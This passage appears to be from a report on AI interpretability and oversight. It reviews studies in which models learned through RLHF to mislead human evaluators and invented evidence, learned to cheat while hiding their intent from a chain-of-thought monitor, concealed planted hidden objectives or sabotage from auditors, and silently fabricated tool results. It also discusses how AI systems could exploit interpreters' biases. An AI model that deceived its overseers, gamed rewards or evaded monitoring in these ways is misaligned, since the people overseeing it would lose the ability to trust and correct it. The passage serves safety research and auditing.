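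METR's argument also depends on what models can do without writing it down, and on whether they can control what they write. In its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), OpenAI reported that the model's monitorability, or how well an observer can detect its behaviour from its reasoning, was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show how often it would do so in ordinary use. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden codes in the reasoning, but it concluded that developers also need auditing methods that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

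## What happens when explanations are rewarded

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's responses. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, then train the first model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If people can't tell a convincing mistake from a correct answer, this training could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

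### Convincing people of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

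For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the human evaluators, who had written only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

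The researchers then had 35 experienced readers judge the answers and 10 students of computing or electronics judge the programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
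|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The acceptance rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which problems it failed. The evaluators also didn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes for both sets of answers and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF than on those written before it.

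Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its incorrect programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote and were harder to read.

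When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the choice of reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

They also tried a detector that reads a model's activations. It did little better than chance here, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The model tested here may have learned a persuasive style without representing which claims were false. But the detector could also have failed for other reasons, so this is weak evidence about what the model represented.

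### What the reward model could not see

The study's training setup had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models scored arguments about a passage without receiving the passage. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which, according to GPT-4o, lacked the information needed to answer between 86% and 88% of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the resulting models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

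A model in this position can seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model can't recognize it anyway, so the main way to get a higher score is to write persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues corrected the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had the model reason in writing before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they removed most of the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose. The missing text therefore explains much of why accuracy didn't improve in the original study.

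Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators, so nobody knows how convincing people would have found the remaining wrong answers. They also retrained only one of the three systems. In the programming task, the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a strict length limit may have encouraged the model to write dense code. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the original study shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training, and their results support that doubt.

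The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier research could not read the whole passage either. They replied that those judges had other help in deciding whether an argument was correct.

The flawed version of the reading task may be the closer comparison for explanations of a model's internals, because a rater sees the explanation but not the computation it describes, just as the reward model received the argument but not the passage. Developers can fix the reading task by supplying the passage, but they can't supply a model's computation in a form that a rater could check in three minutes. Wen and colleagues studied answers and the arguments for them, so applying their results to explanations of internals is an inference, but it suggests that approval would be an especially poor reward for those explanations.

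### Explanations that leave out a forbidden clue

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested explanations more directly in *Truthful or Fabricated?*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a useful clue and told the model not to use it. In one task, the prompt contained an algebra question, its worked solution, and worked solutions to other problems. In the other, the model had to choose "his" or "her" for a sentence about someone in a particular job, such as a toolmaker, without relying on stereotypes.

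The researchers tested whether the clue mattered by replacing the solution with an unrelated one, or the job with a neutral word such as "person". Having the solution raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, but the share of explanations that acknowledged using the solutions differed by only 1.6 points between the two conditions. The model's explanations therefore already left out the clue's influence before the researchers trained the model further.

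The reward models scored correct answers higher than wrong ones, but lowered the score if the explanation mentioned using the forbidden solution. A response that used the solution without mentioning it received the full reward.

Selection alone changed the results. When the researchers generated 16 responses per question and kept the one with the highest reward, accuracy on the algebra questions rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgement fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Not all of the improvement came from copying, because the advantage of having the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points. On the pronoun task, stereotyped choices rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and acknowledgement rose by less, from 23.3% to 30.3%.

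Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model on such preferences. For each question, a reward model ranked ten responses, and the training made the highest-ranked response more likely and the lowest-ranked less likely. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The answer was the one the clue pointed to.
- The explanation did not acknowledge the clue.
- The model gave a different answer without the clue.

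They also tested a remedy that gives the reward model evidence about what influenced the answer. Whenever removing the clue changed the answer, they added a sentence to the response saying that the model had used the clue. The reward model could then lower the score even if the explanation didn't mention the clue. In the version shown here, they added the sentence only if the original answer matched the one the clue pointed to.

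| Further training of the model | Unfaithful, algebra, one answer | Unfaithful, algebra, majority of 16 answers | Unfaithful, pronouns, one answer | Unfaithful, pronouns, majority of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| Larger reward model | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| Larger reward model with the added sentence | 23.6% | 32.5% | 12.3% | 11.7% |
| Smaller reward model | 25.7% | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
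| Smaller reward model with the added sentence | 22.8% | 31.6% | 7.4% | 3.9% |

Ordinary preference training made unfaithful explanations more common in six of the eight comparisons, though some of the increases were small. In the other two, both on the pronoun task with the smaller reward model, unfaithful explanations became less common. The effect therefore depends on which explanations the reward model scores highly.

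The remedy worked well for pronouns but helped only slightly with algebra, where the share for the majority answer stayed above its level before training. A simpler version, which added the sentence whenever the two answers differed, was less reliable on algebra. The simpler version doesn't require knowing which answer the clue favours, but it also reacts to changes unrelated to the clue.

The remedy also doesn't reward honesty directly. Ferreira and colleagues added the sentence whether or not the explanation had acknowledged the clue, so the reward model penalized using the clue in either case. A model can therefore lower the unfaithful share by relying on the clue less, without making its explanations any more honest. Still, models usually acknowledged the clue more often than they did after ordinary preference training, so the remedy seems to have had some effect on honesty too.

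To use the method, developers need to know which clue to remove and be able to remove it cleanly. That is easy for a worked solution and much harder for an influence nobody suspects. But the method shows that the reward can depend on an experiment as well as on the text. Li, Guo and colleagues did this more directly by training models to predict the measured effects of removing hints. The explanations became more accurate, so training explanations is not harmful in itself.

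### Penalizing undesirable reasoning

Developers could also try to improve a model's reasoning by penalizing text that mentions bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes an experiment with models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. Their chains of thought often stated the plan to cheat, so another model caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the models' actions.

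The researchers then reduced the reward whenever this monitor flagged the reasoning. With this penalty, the models cheated less often and completed more tasks honestly. But they still cheated some of the time, and their reasoning now gave so little sign of it that the monitor missed almost all of it.

OpenAI describes the models as having learned to hide their intent, but the same result could occur without a plan to deceive. The penalty makes flagged wording less common, and it affects cheating only to the extent that the two occur together. If a model can cheat without writing down its plan, training can remove the written plan and leave the cheating. The experiment doesn't show whether the models' activations still represented the plan.

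The monitor read only the reasoning during this training, because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of penalizing the reasoning. A monitor that also had access to the actions would probably have caught some of the remaining cheating. But penalties based on actions also miss some cheating, particularly when the work is too long or complicated for anyone to check.

### Keeping reasoning away from graders

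OpenAI concluded that developers should avoid putting strong optimization pressure directly on the reasoning of their most capable models. In practice, this means the graders that determine a model's reward should see its answers and actions but not its chain of thought. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning, as long as its output doesn't affect the reward.

The rule also applies to graders that nobody asked to assess the reasoning. Suppose a grader is told to judge only whether an answer is helpful, but it can also see that the model wrote "I'm mostly guessing here" in its reasoning. If the grader lowers the score slightly because of that remark, training will discourage the model from writing down its uncertainty. Training could discourage remarks about hints, tests or doubtful motives in the same way.

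Developers have accidentally broken the rule against letting graders see a model's reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI found this had happened to several recent models during part of their training. OpenAI had asked Redwood, an AI safety organization, to comment on its draft disclosure. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of training episodes. OpenAI found the problem when it built a system to detect such exposure and used it to check earlier training.

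Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a larger case at Anthropic, where an error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 had a second, smaller exposure near the end of its training, and a miscommunication had led to exposure in Opus 4.

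To look for damage, OpenAI checked whether seeing the reasoning changed the graders' scores, and measured monitorability at different points in the affected training. It found no clear effect in either check. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and found its monitorability unchanged, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. Monitorability is not the same as faithfulness, because a model's reasoning could reveal that it is about to cheat but still misdescribe how it reached an answer.

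Redwood Research mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that the exposure probably did little harm. The review estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the concern that the exposure would otherwise have raised. The remaining concern is about rare statements, which an average could easily miss. For example, suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the exposed episodes, and the grader penalized only those:

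1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 15 in every million training episodes

Training might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal while leaving the rest of its reasoning unchanged. The monitorability score would then stay the same. The comparison of graders might not detect the problem either, because graders with slightly different instructions could plausibly disagree about 3% of the time even without seeing the reasoning. A 1% difference would be indistinguishable from that variation.

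This scenario is hypothetical, and the review estimates about a 3% chance that the exposure suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or similarly worrying matters. OpenAI staff said they considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning, nearly all with more affected samples than the released models had. The properties it tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, didn't change substantially. This is good evidence about those properties, but a model's rare admissions may respond differently to training.

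Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't remove all pressure on it. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding a certain style of answer can also change the reasoning. Developers also sometimes train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on habits from earlier training. Redwood Research thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's accidental exposure of reasoning to graders.

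OpenAI has reported that reinforcement learning at current scales does not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. In its own tests, however, GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, and the tests did not identify the cause. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment, which should make a large decline easier to notice.

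The rule can't protect self-explanations in the same way, because they are responses that people read and rate. Developers could exclude them from training, but rewards for other answers would still influence how the model explains itself.

### Whether explanations should aim to be plausible

Some developers train explanation methods to produce plausible results. For image classifiers, they often measure plausibility as the overlap between the regions an explanation highlights and those a person marked as important. In *The XAI alignment problem*, a position paper with no new experiments, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue that nobody should use this overlap as a goal when designing or comparing explanation methods.

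If nobody has checked that a method is faithful, training it for plausibility can make its explanations more human-like even when they have no connection to the model's decision, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's text generator. A doctor could then accept a wrong diagnosis because the highlighted region looks medically sensible.

If the method is faithful and must stay so, its explanations can become more human-like only if the model starts to use more human-like reasons. Jin and colleagues warn that this could make the model less accurate, since machines may solve a problem well in ways that people don't. It could also improve the model, for example if the model had been relying on a hospital's label in the corner of a scan. Either way, the developers have changed the model and should test whether the new version makes better decisions.

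Jin and colleagues argue that people use explanations to decide whether to trust a decision, expecting a good decision to come with a sensible explanation and a bad one with a weaker explanation. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 scans correctly and gives a plausible explanation every time. A doctor who relies on the explanations will accept all 100 decisions, including the 20 that are wrong.

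Suppose the explanations look implausible for 15 of the 20 wrong decisions and 5 of the 80 right ones. If the doctor re-examines the 20 scans with implausible explanations and classifies them all correctly, the number of correct decisions rises from 80 to 95. The implausible explanations are useful because they show the doctor which scans to check again. Training that makes every explanation plausible would remove this signal.

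For this reason, Jin and colleagues would keep measuring plausibility. They suggest rewarding methods whose explanations are more plausible when the model is right than when it is wrong, or whose implausible explanations reveal that the model has learned a misleading pattern. Developers would still need to check faithfulness separately, since a method could learn to signal errors without describing the model's reasons, as the hypothetical system did by highlighting punctuation whenever it was wrong.

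### Readable form and accurate content

An explanation is useful only if people can understand it. Developers therefore have to apply some pressure toward readability, as Anthropic's researchers did with the warm start for their natural language autoencoders.

Jin and colleagues agree that explanations need an understandable form, but they object to requiring the same content that a person would have given. In their research, neurosurgeons looked at heat maps from a model that graded brain tumours. The neurosurgeons preferred maps that missed some important regions to maps that highlighted unexpected ones, because they found the unexpected regions confusing.

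A heat map shows only that a region influenced the grade. The doctor has to infer why, for example that the region shows a certain feature of the tumour and that this feature indicates a high grade. If the region is unfamiliar, the doctor has no medical knowledge on which to base that inference. Making the map more plausible would move the highlight to a familiar region. A better explanation would keep the highlight where it is and describe what the model detected there, which would also leave less room for doctors to read their own expectations into the map.

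Rewarding explanations can change their form, which is how they present their claims, or their content, which is the set of claims they make. Developers could check which has changed by listing an explanation's claims before and after training. For example, an explanation of a loan refusal might cite income and postcode before training. If it cites the same two factors afterward in clearer sentences, only the form has changed. If it no longer mentions postcode, the training has changed the content, even if its only stated aim was clarity.

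Some requirements about an explanation's style also affect its content. A word limit forces the explainer to leave something out, and the score determines what is left out. A rule to use familiar terms can replace an unusual concept with the nearest ordinary one, as can happen with feature labels. These requirements may still be worth keeping despite their effects on content.

Rewarding approval is also a poor way to make text readable. After RLHF, the incorrect programs in Wen and colleagues' study won more approval even though they were harder to follow. The length limit may have contributed to this, but people could still approve of work they found hard to read. Developers who want readable explanations would do better to measure readability separately, for example by asking readers to restate an explanation's claims.

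OpenAI suggests that developers who want to show users a presentable chain of thought have a separate model summarize it, so that the original reasoning isn't under pressure to look presentable. The summary may omit or distort something, but a reviewer can find such errors by comparing it with the original, which is far easier than comparing a text with a model's activations. Users who see only the summary depend on the developer or an outside auditor to make this comparison.

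## Audits in which the right answer is known

Researchers sometimes plant a secret in a model so that they have a known answer to check explanations against, then see whether auditors can find it.

Suppose an auditor notices that a model puts chocolate in savoury dishes and concludes that its training data contained too many desserts. For an ordinary model, this explanation would be hard to disprove. But if researchers trained the model to add chocolate for another reason, they can tell that the explanation is wrong, however sensible it sounds.

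Researchers who plant a secret in a model know what they trained it to do, but they don't necessarily know what it now computes. Training can have unintended effects, so they also need to check that the model behaves as planned.

### A model that tries to please reward models

Marks and colleagues built a model of this kind for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5, describe two stages of training:

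1. The model read documents about an invented research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models were said to share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

The model ended up with dozens of odd habits, all because it did what it believed reward models would score highly. To win, an auditor had to discover this cause, not just list the habits.

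Anthropic gave the challenge to human research teams before it tried automated auditors. Marks and colleagues introduced a technique in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, since it might reveal there what it had learned to hide as an assistant. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools.

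According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in this earlier work depended on access to the model's training data. Bricken and colleagues' agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about the invented paper. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents.

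An auditor who finds those documents gets the right answer from the training data, not from the model's activations. That approach would fail if the harmful data were extremely rare, or if no particular documents had caused the problem.

### Automated auditors with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether auditors could succeed without the training data. They trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a sparse autoencoder only on generic text. For the auditor, they used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because that model had no information about the published challenge. They varied which tools the agent had and how much training data it could search.

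Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports that without training data, agents with NLAs found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without NLAs found it in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools.

In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and ran the NLA across the response. Some of the NLA's descriptions labeled the habit an example of known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. It did not reliably help the agent in any condition.

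NLAs made the agents several times more likely to find the motive, although the agents still missed it in at least 85% of runs. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. They mainly helped the agents connect a habit they had already noticed to its cause.

NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data. But agents did better when they could search only the text from the first stage, which contained the documents about the invented paper. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit in that condition. Agents that could search everything mostly searched the data from later training, because they seemed to expect such problems to come from there. Like the expert data scientists who studied the Titanic model, they lost time on a reasonable but wrong hypothesis.

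The researchers used some knowledge of the answer to set up the test. Their NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs that read a later layer often mentioned specific biases but never connected them to reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the target model, so its weights also contained what the target had learned about the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training drew out this knowledge. The audit is legitimate because developers can copy their own models, but a correct description may have come from the verbalizer's memory. An auditor wins by reaching the right conclusion, which is possible even if some descriptions are unfaithful.

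### A change to the grading rubric

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports. A report succeeded if it established that the target model knew its habits matched documented biases of reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with Bricken and colleagues' rubric, but found that it gave too little credit for evidence from the model's internals, so they added a clause to credit it. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the grader's results agreed with theirs, and used the final version for every run.

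The change is reasonable, because a rubric that favoured evidence from documents would penalize agents that had no documents to search. However, the NLA's developers wrote the clause, and it suits a tool that produces sentences. The clause applied equally to sparse autoencoders, but a sparse autoencoder can point to reward-model bias only if one of its features has a label describing that bias.

The clause can change how much evidence a report needs to win, but it can't make a false conclusion win, because the right answer is fixed. An agent that quotes one striking NLA sentence might win, although the same sentence would be weak evidence in an audit where nobody knew the answer. Grading every report under both rubrics would show how much of the NLA's advantage depends on the clause. Until that is done, the size of the advantage is less certain than its existence.

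The test also had only one target, which was guilty, so it can't show how often an agent with an NLA would accuse an innocent model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a different exercise that included innocent models. A person working with an automated agent identified three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The result is encouraging, but the exercise included only five models, and the saboteurs had no training in concealment.

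### Longer training and vaguer descriptions

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed smaller tests with known answers for NLAs that describe Qwen3-8B, an open model.

- *Latent knowledge.* The researchers collected blog posts, old books and English essays for which they knew the author's age group, the period or the author's native language. They asked Qwen for these facts in 32 different ways. For almost every wording, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself.
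- *Misleading hints.* Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square to find out whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to work this out from an NLA description.
- *Silent fabrication.* Qwen received clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and the researchers kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. They checked whether NLA descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". The results varied so much between training runs that they did not use this test to compare NLAs.

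The researchers used these and several simpler tests to track 12 training runs. Every score rose steeply in the first 100 steps. Over the next 400 steps, scores for detecting a planted secret word mostly kept rising, while those for hints and authors' ages stayed flat. Scores for dating books and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer fell, even though the NLAs were still getting better at reconstructing activations.

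Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some information may be missing from the activations, and that other information may be present but contribute little to the reconstruction. A description has limited space, so it can leave out a detail that would help an auditor in favor of one that helps the reconstructor. Optimizing these NLAs for reconstruction made some descriptions less useful, even though the NLAs were not rewarded for sounding convincing.

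They also tried to reduce false claims by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare each description with the text and adjust the reward. When they did this throughout training, false claims became less common, apparently because the descriptions became vaguer, even though Claude was instructed to give almost no credit for vague statements. For a text announcing a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA's description placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the description from the NLA trained for accuracy mentioned only a "likely university setting".

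Applying the accuracy reward only during a final 50 steps worked much better, making claims substantially more accurate and descriptions only slightly vaguer. But the judge was instructed to ignore claims it could not check, including any about the model's inner state. Auditors often care most about those claims, and this training does not directly reward the NLA for getting them right.

### What a reader can learn from the text alone

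In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, mostly to prompts from real users. An AI investigator then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

Gemma-3-27B, an open model, explained code containing a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function could return. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30. The change shows that the names caused the mistake, so explanations of it can be checked against a known cause without any special training.

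The researchers turned such experiments into a prediction test. A second model, the predictor, reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The measured change was at least 50 points in cases where the right answer was yes, and at most 15 where it was no. The "no" cases are hard to rule out at a glance, because the investigator had thought each of these causes worth testing.

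Some predictors could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The researchers judged each tool by what it added:

uplift = score with the conversation and the tool − score with the conversation alone

The comparison with the baseline matters because a capable reader can often guess the cause of a behaviour from the conversation, and a description of the activations repeats much of the conversation's content. Without the baseline, the tool would get credit for the reader's guess. Li and colleagues used a text-only model to show the same problem in tests of earlier methods for describing activations.

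The scores below cover 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma-3-27B. Each score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1.

| Predictor | Conversation alone | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
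| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini significantly worse. The researchers also found no improvement on Qwen3-8B or when they allowed more uses of each tool. Three of the four researchers had worked on the original NLA paper, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain the results.

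The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. A judge found an explicit statement of the cause in only three of the 479 cases where the edit changed the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have treated the missing connection as evidence that the edit had no effect. When the NLA's descriptions changed Claude's answer, it usually switched to predicting no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% for edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% for edits that did not.

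Sometimes a description was plausible but misled the predictor. In an example from an earlier run, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from an unrelated tool's default setting, which was visible in the text. The NLA's descriptions referred to listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity. It lowered its estimate of the chance that changing the default setting would matter from 56% to 32%. In fact, the change eliminated the behaviour.

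Karvonen and colleagues applied a similar baseline to four case studies from the NLA paper, including the unexpected Russian answers and the rigged calculator. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for likely explanations. For every behaviour, the models' first three guesses included the cause reported in the NLA paper in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the reported causes when they wrote the descriptions, so their wording may have helped the models. The result suggests that auditors could have thought of these causes without an NLA, though it doesn't make the original findings wrong.

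The researchers also used CHIVE's results as training data. Two Qwen models learned to predict how edits would change their own behaviour about as accurately as Claude Opus 4.8 did when reading the same conversations. In a separate comparison, a different model trained on the same data predicted a model's behaviour just as well as that model did itself. This gave no evidence of privileged access, although Li, Guo and colleagues had found such evidence with the same pair of models on a narrower task. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak observers predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong.

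CHIVE covers only behaviour whose cause researchers can isolate by editing a prompt. Interpretability tools may be more useful where no such edit exists, for example to find out whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested affected its answer. The highest achievable score is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. Still, if a tool adds nothing when researchers can check its results, they have little reason to trust it on behaviour they can't check.

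### How planted secrets differ from natural causes

The NLA helped auditors find the planted motive but did not help explain ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted secret tends to appear in the activations as something foreign to the conversation, such as a reference to reward-model bias in the middle of a recipe. For models trained to hide a secret word, one successful strategy was to flag concepts that were active at the start of a reply but appeared nowhere in the conversation. When Gemma misread "max" and "min", the cause was already in the prompt, so there was nothing foreign to notice.

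The way researchers plant a hidden behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a country, and to avoid confessing when asked. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It had ten guesses per run and needed only one to be right, so a convincing wrong answer did little to lower its score.

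The best tool, which did not read activations, used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, five tools that read or alter activations had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. These tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. The model that tries to please reward models also learned about its biases from documents, so it may be one of the easier targets.

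Marks and colleagues' model learned to conceal its motive in its answers, and the *AuditBench* models learned not to confess in theirs. Their training did not reward activations that an NLA or a sparse autoencoder would misdescribe. Even so, tools that helped with the easier *AuditBench* models often made the agent less successful against those trained more strongly not to confess. The win rates therefore apply to secrets that a model hides from people who talk to it, and they could be lower for a model that had also learned to hide from the tools.

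## Whether an AI system could exploit its interpreters' biases

The *AuditBench* models learned to hide a behaviour from people who talked to them. A model that could also take advantage of how people read explanations would be harder to audit, because its auditors would be satisfied with what they found. The argument that this could happen has five premises:

1. Interpreters, the people and models that read, judge or write explanations, accept explanations partly because they are convincing.
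2. Interpreters' errors are systematic, which means that different interpreters tend to make the same ones.
3. An AI system can learn those errors.
4. The system can influence the explanations that interpreters receive.
5. Training, or the system's own aims, favours explanations that take advantage of the errors.

The first two premises are about readers, and the evidence for them is fairly good. Data scientists accepted a faulty chart because it seemed to make sense, and annotators agreed on patterns in arbitrary directions of BERT's activations. There is less evidence about interpretability specialists, but no evidence that they are immune to these mistakes.

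The argument that an AI system could exploit its interpreters' biases has two versions. In one, researchers or a training process keep the explanations that convince people, so the errors people share affect which explanations survive. This requires no intent from the system, which doesn't even need to represent the true reason for its behavior. In the other, the system intentionally deceives its interpreters to pursue an aim its developers don't share. The explanations could be equally wrong in both versions, so a wrong explanation is not enough to show intent.

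### Selection without intent

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the effect of selection alone. Suppose a researcher is choosing among 100 candidate explanations of a model's behaviour. Each has some faithfulness, *F*, and some appeal, *B*, which comes from features such as familiar vocabulary and is unrelated to faithfulness. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0, with variance 1 for *F* and *s*² for *B*. The researcher can't observe *F* separately, so they keep the candidate with the highest *F* + *B*.

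The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of F + B is √(1 + s²), and faithfulness accounts for a share of 1 ÷ (1 + s²) of the winner's expected score. Therefore:

expected apparent score of the winner = 2.51 × √(1 + s²)

expected faithfulness of the winner = 2.51 ÷ √(1 + s²)

| Spread of appeal, *s* | Expected faithfulness of the winner | Expected apparent score of the winner |
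|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 3.55 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 5.61 |

As appeal varies more, the winning explanation looks better but becomes less faithful, even though nobody is trying to mislead. Searching more candidates raises faithfulness less than it raises the apparent score. With 1,000 candidates and *s* = 2, the winner's apparent score rises from 5.61 to 7.25, but its faithfulness rises only from 1.12 to 1.45.

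The winner is still more faithful than the average candidate, however large *s* becomes, because 2.51 ÷ √(1 + s²) never reaches zero. When appeal is independent of faithfulness, a high score can be weak evidence of faithfulness, but it can't be evidence against it. For selection to do worse than a random choice, unfaithful explanations have to be the more appealing ones. If the correlation between *F* and *B* is *ρ*, the formula becomes:

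expected faithfulness of the winner = 2.51 × (1 + ρs) ÷ √(1 + s² + 2ρs)

With *s* = 2, the winner is less faithful than average once *ρ* falls below −0.5. At *ρ* = −0.75, its expected faithfulness is −0.89 and its apparent score is 3.55. The apparent score is also 3.55 in the harmless case where *s* = 1 and the expected faithfulness is 1.77, so the researcher couldn't use the winner's score to tell the two cases apart.

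A negative correlation between persuasiveness and faithfulness doesn't require intent either. It can arise whenever readers find the model's true reason strange or unacceptable, such as a classifier's reliance on the word "Iran". The neurosurgeons disliked heat maps that highlighted unexpected regions, and this preference would have created such a correlation if the model really had used those regions.

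If a system controls *B* and can make any explanation as appealing as readers require, every candidate can reach the same high score, whether or not it is faithful. Choosing by score is then no better than choosing at random, which gives an expected faithfulness of 0. A system with a reason to hide something could do more damage by making only the misleading explanations appealing.

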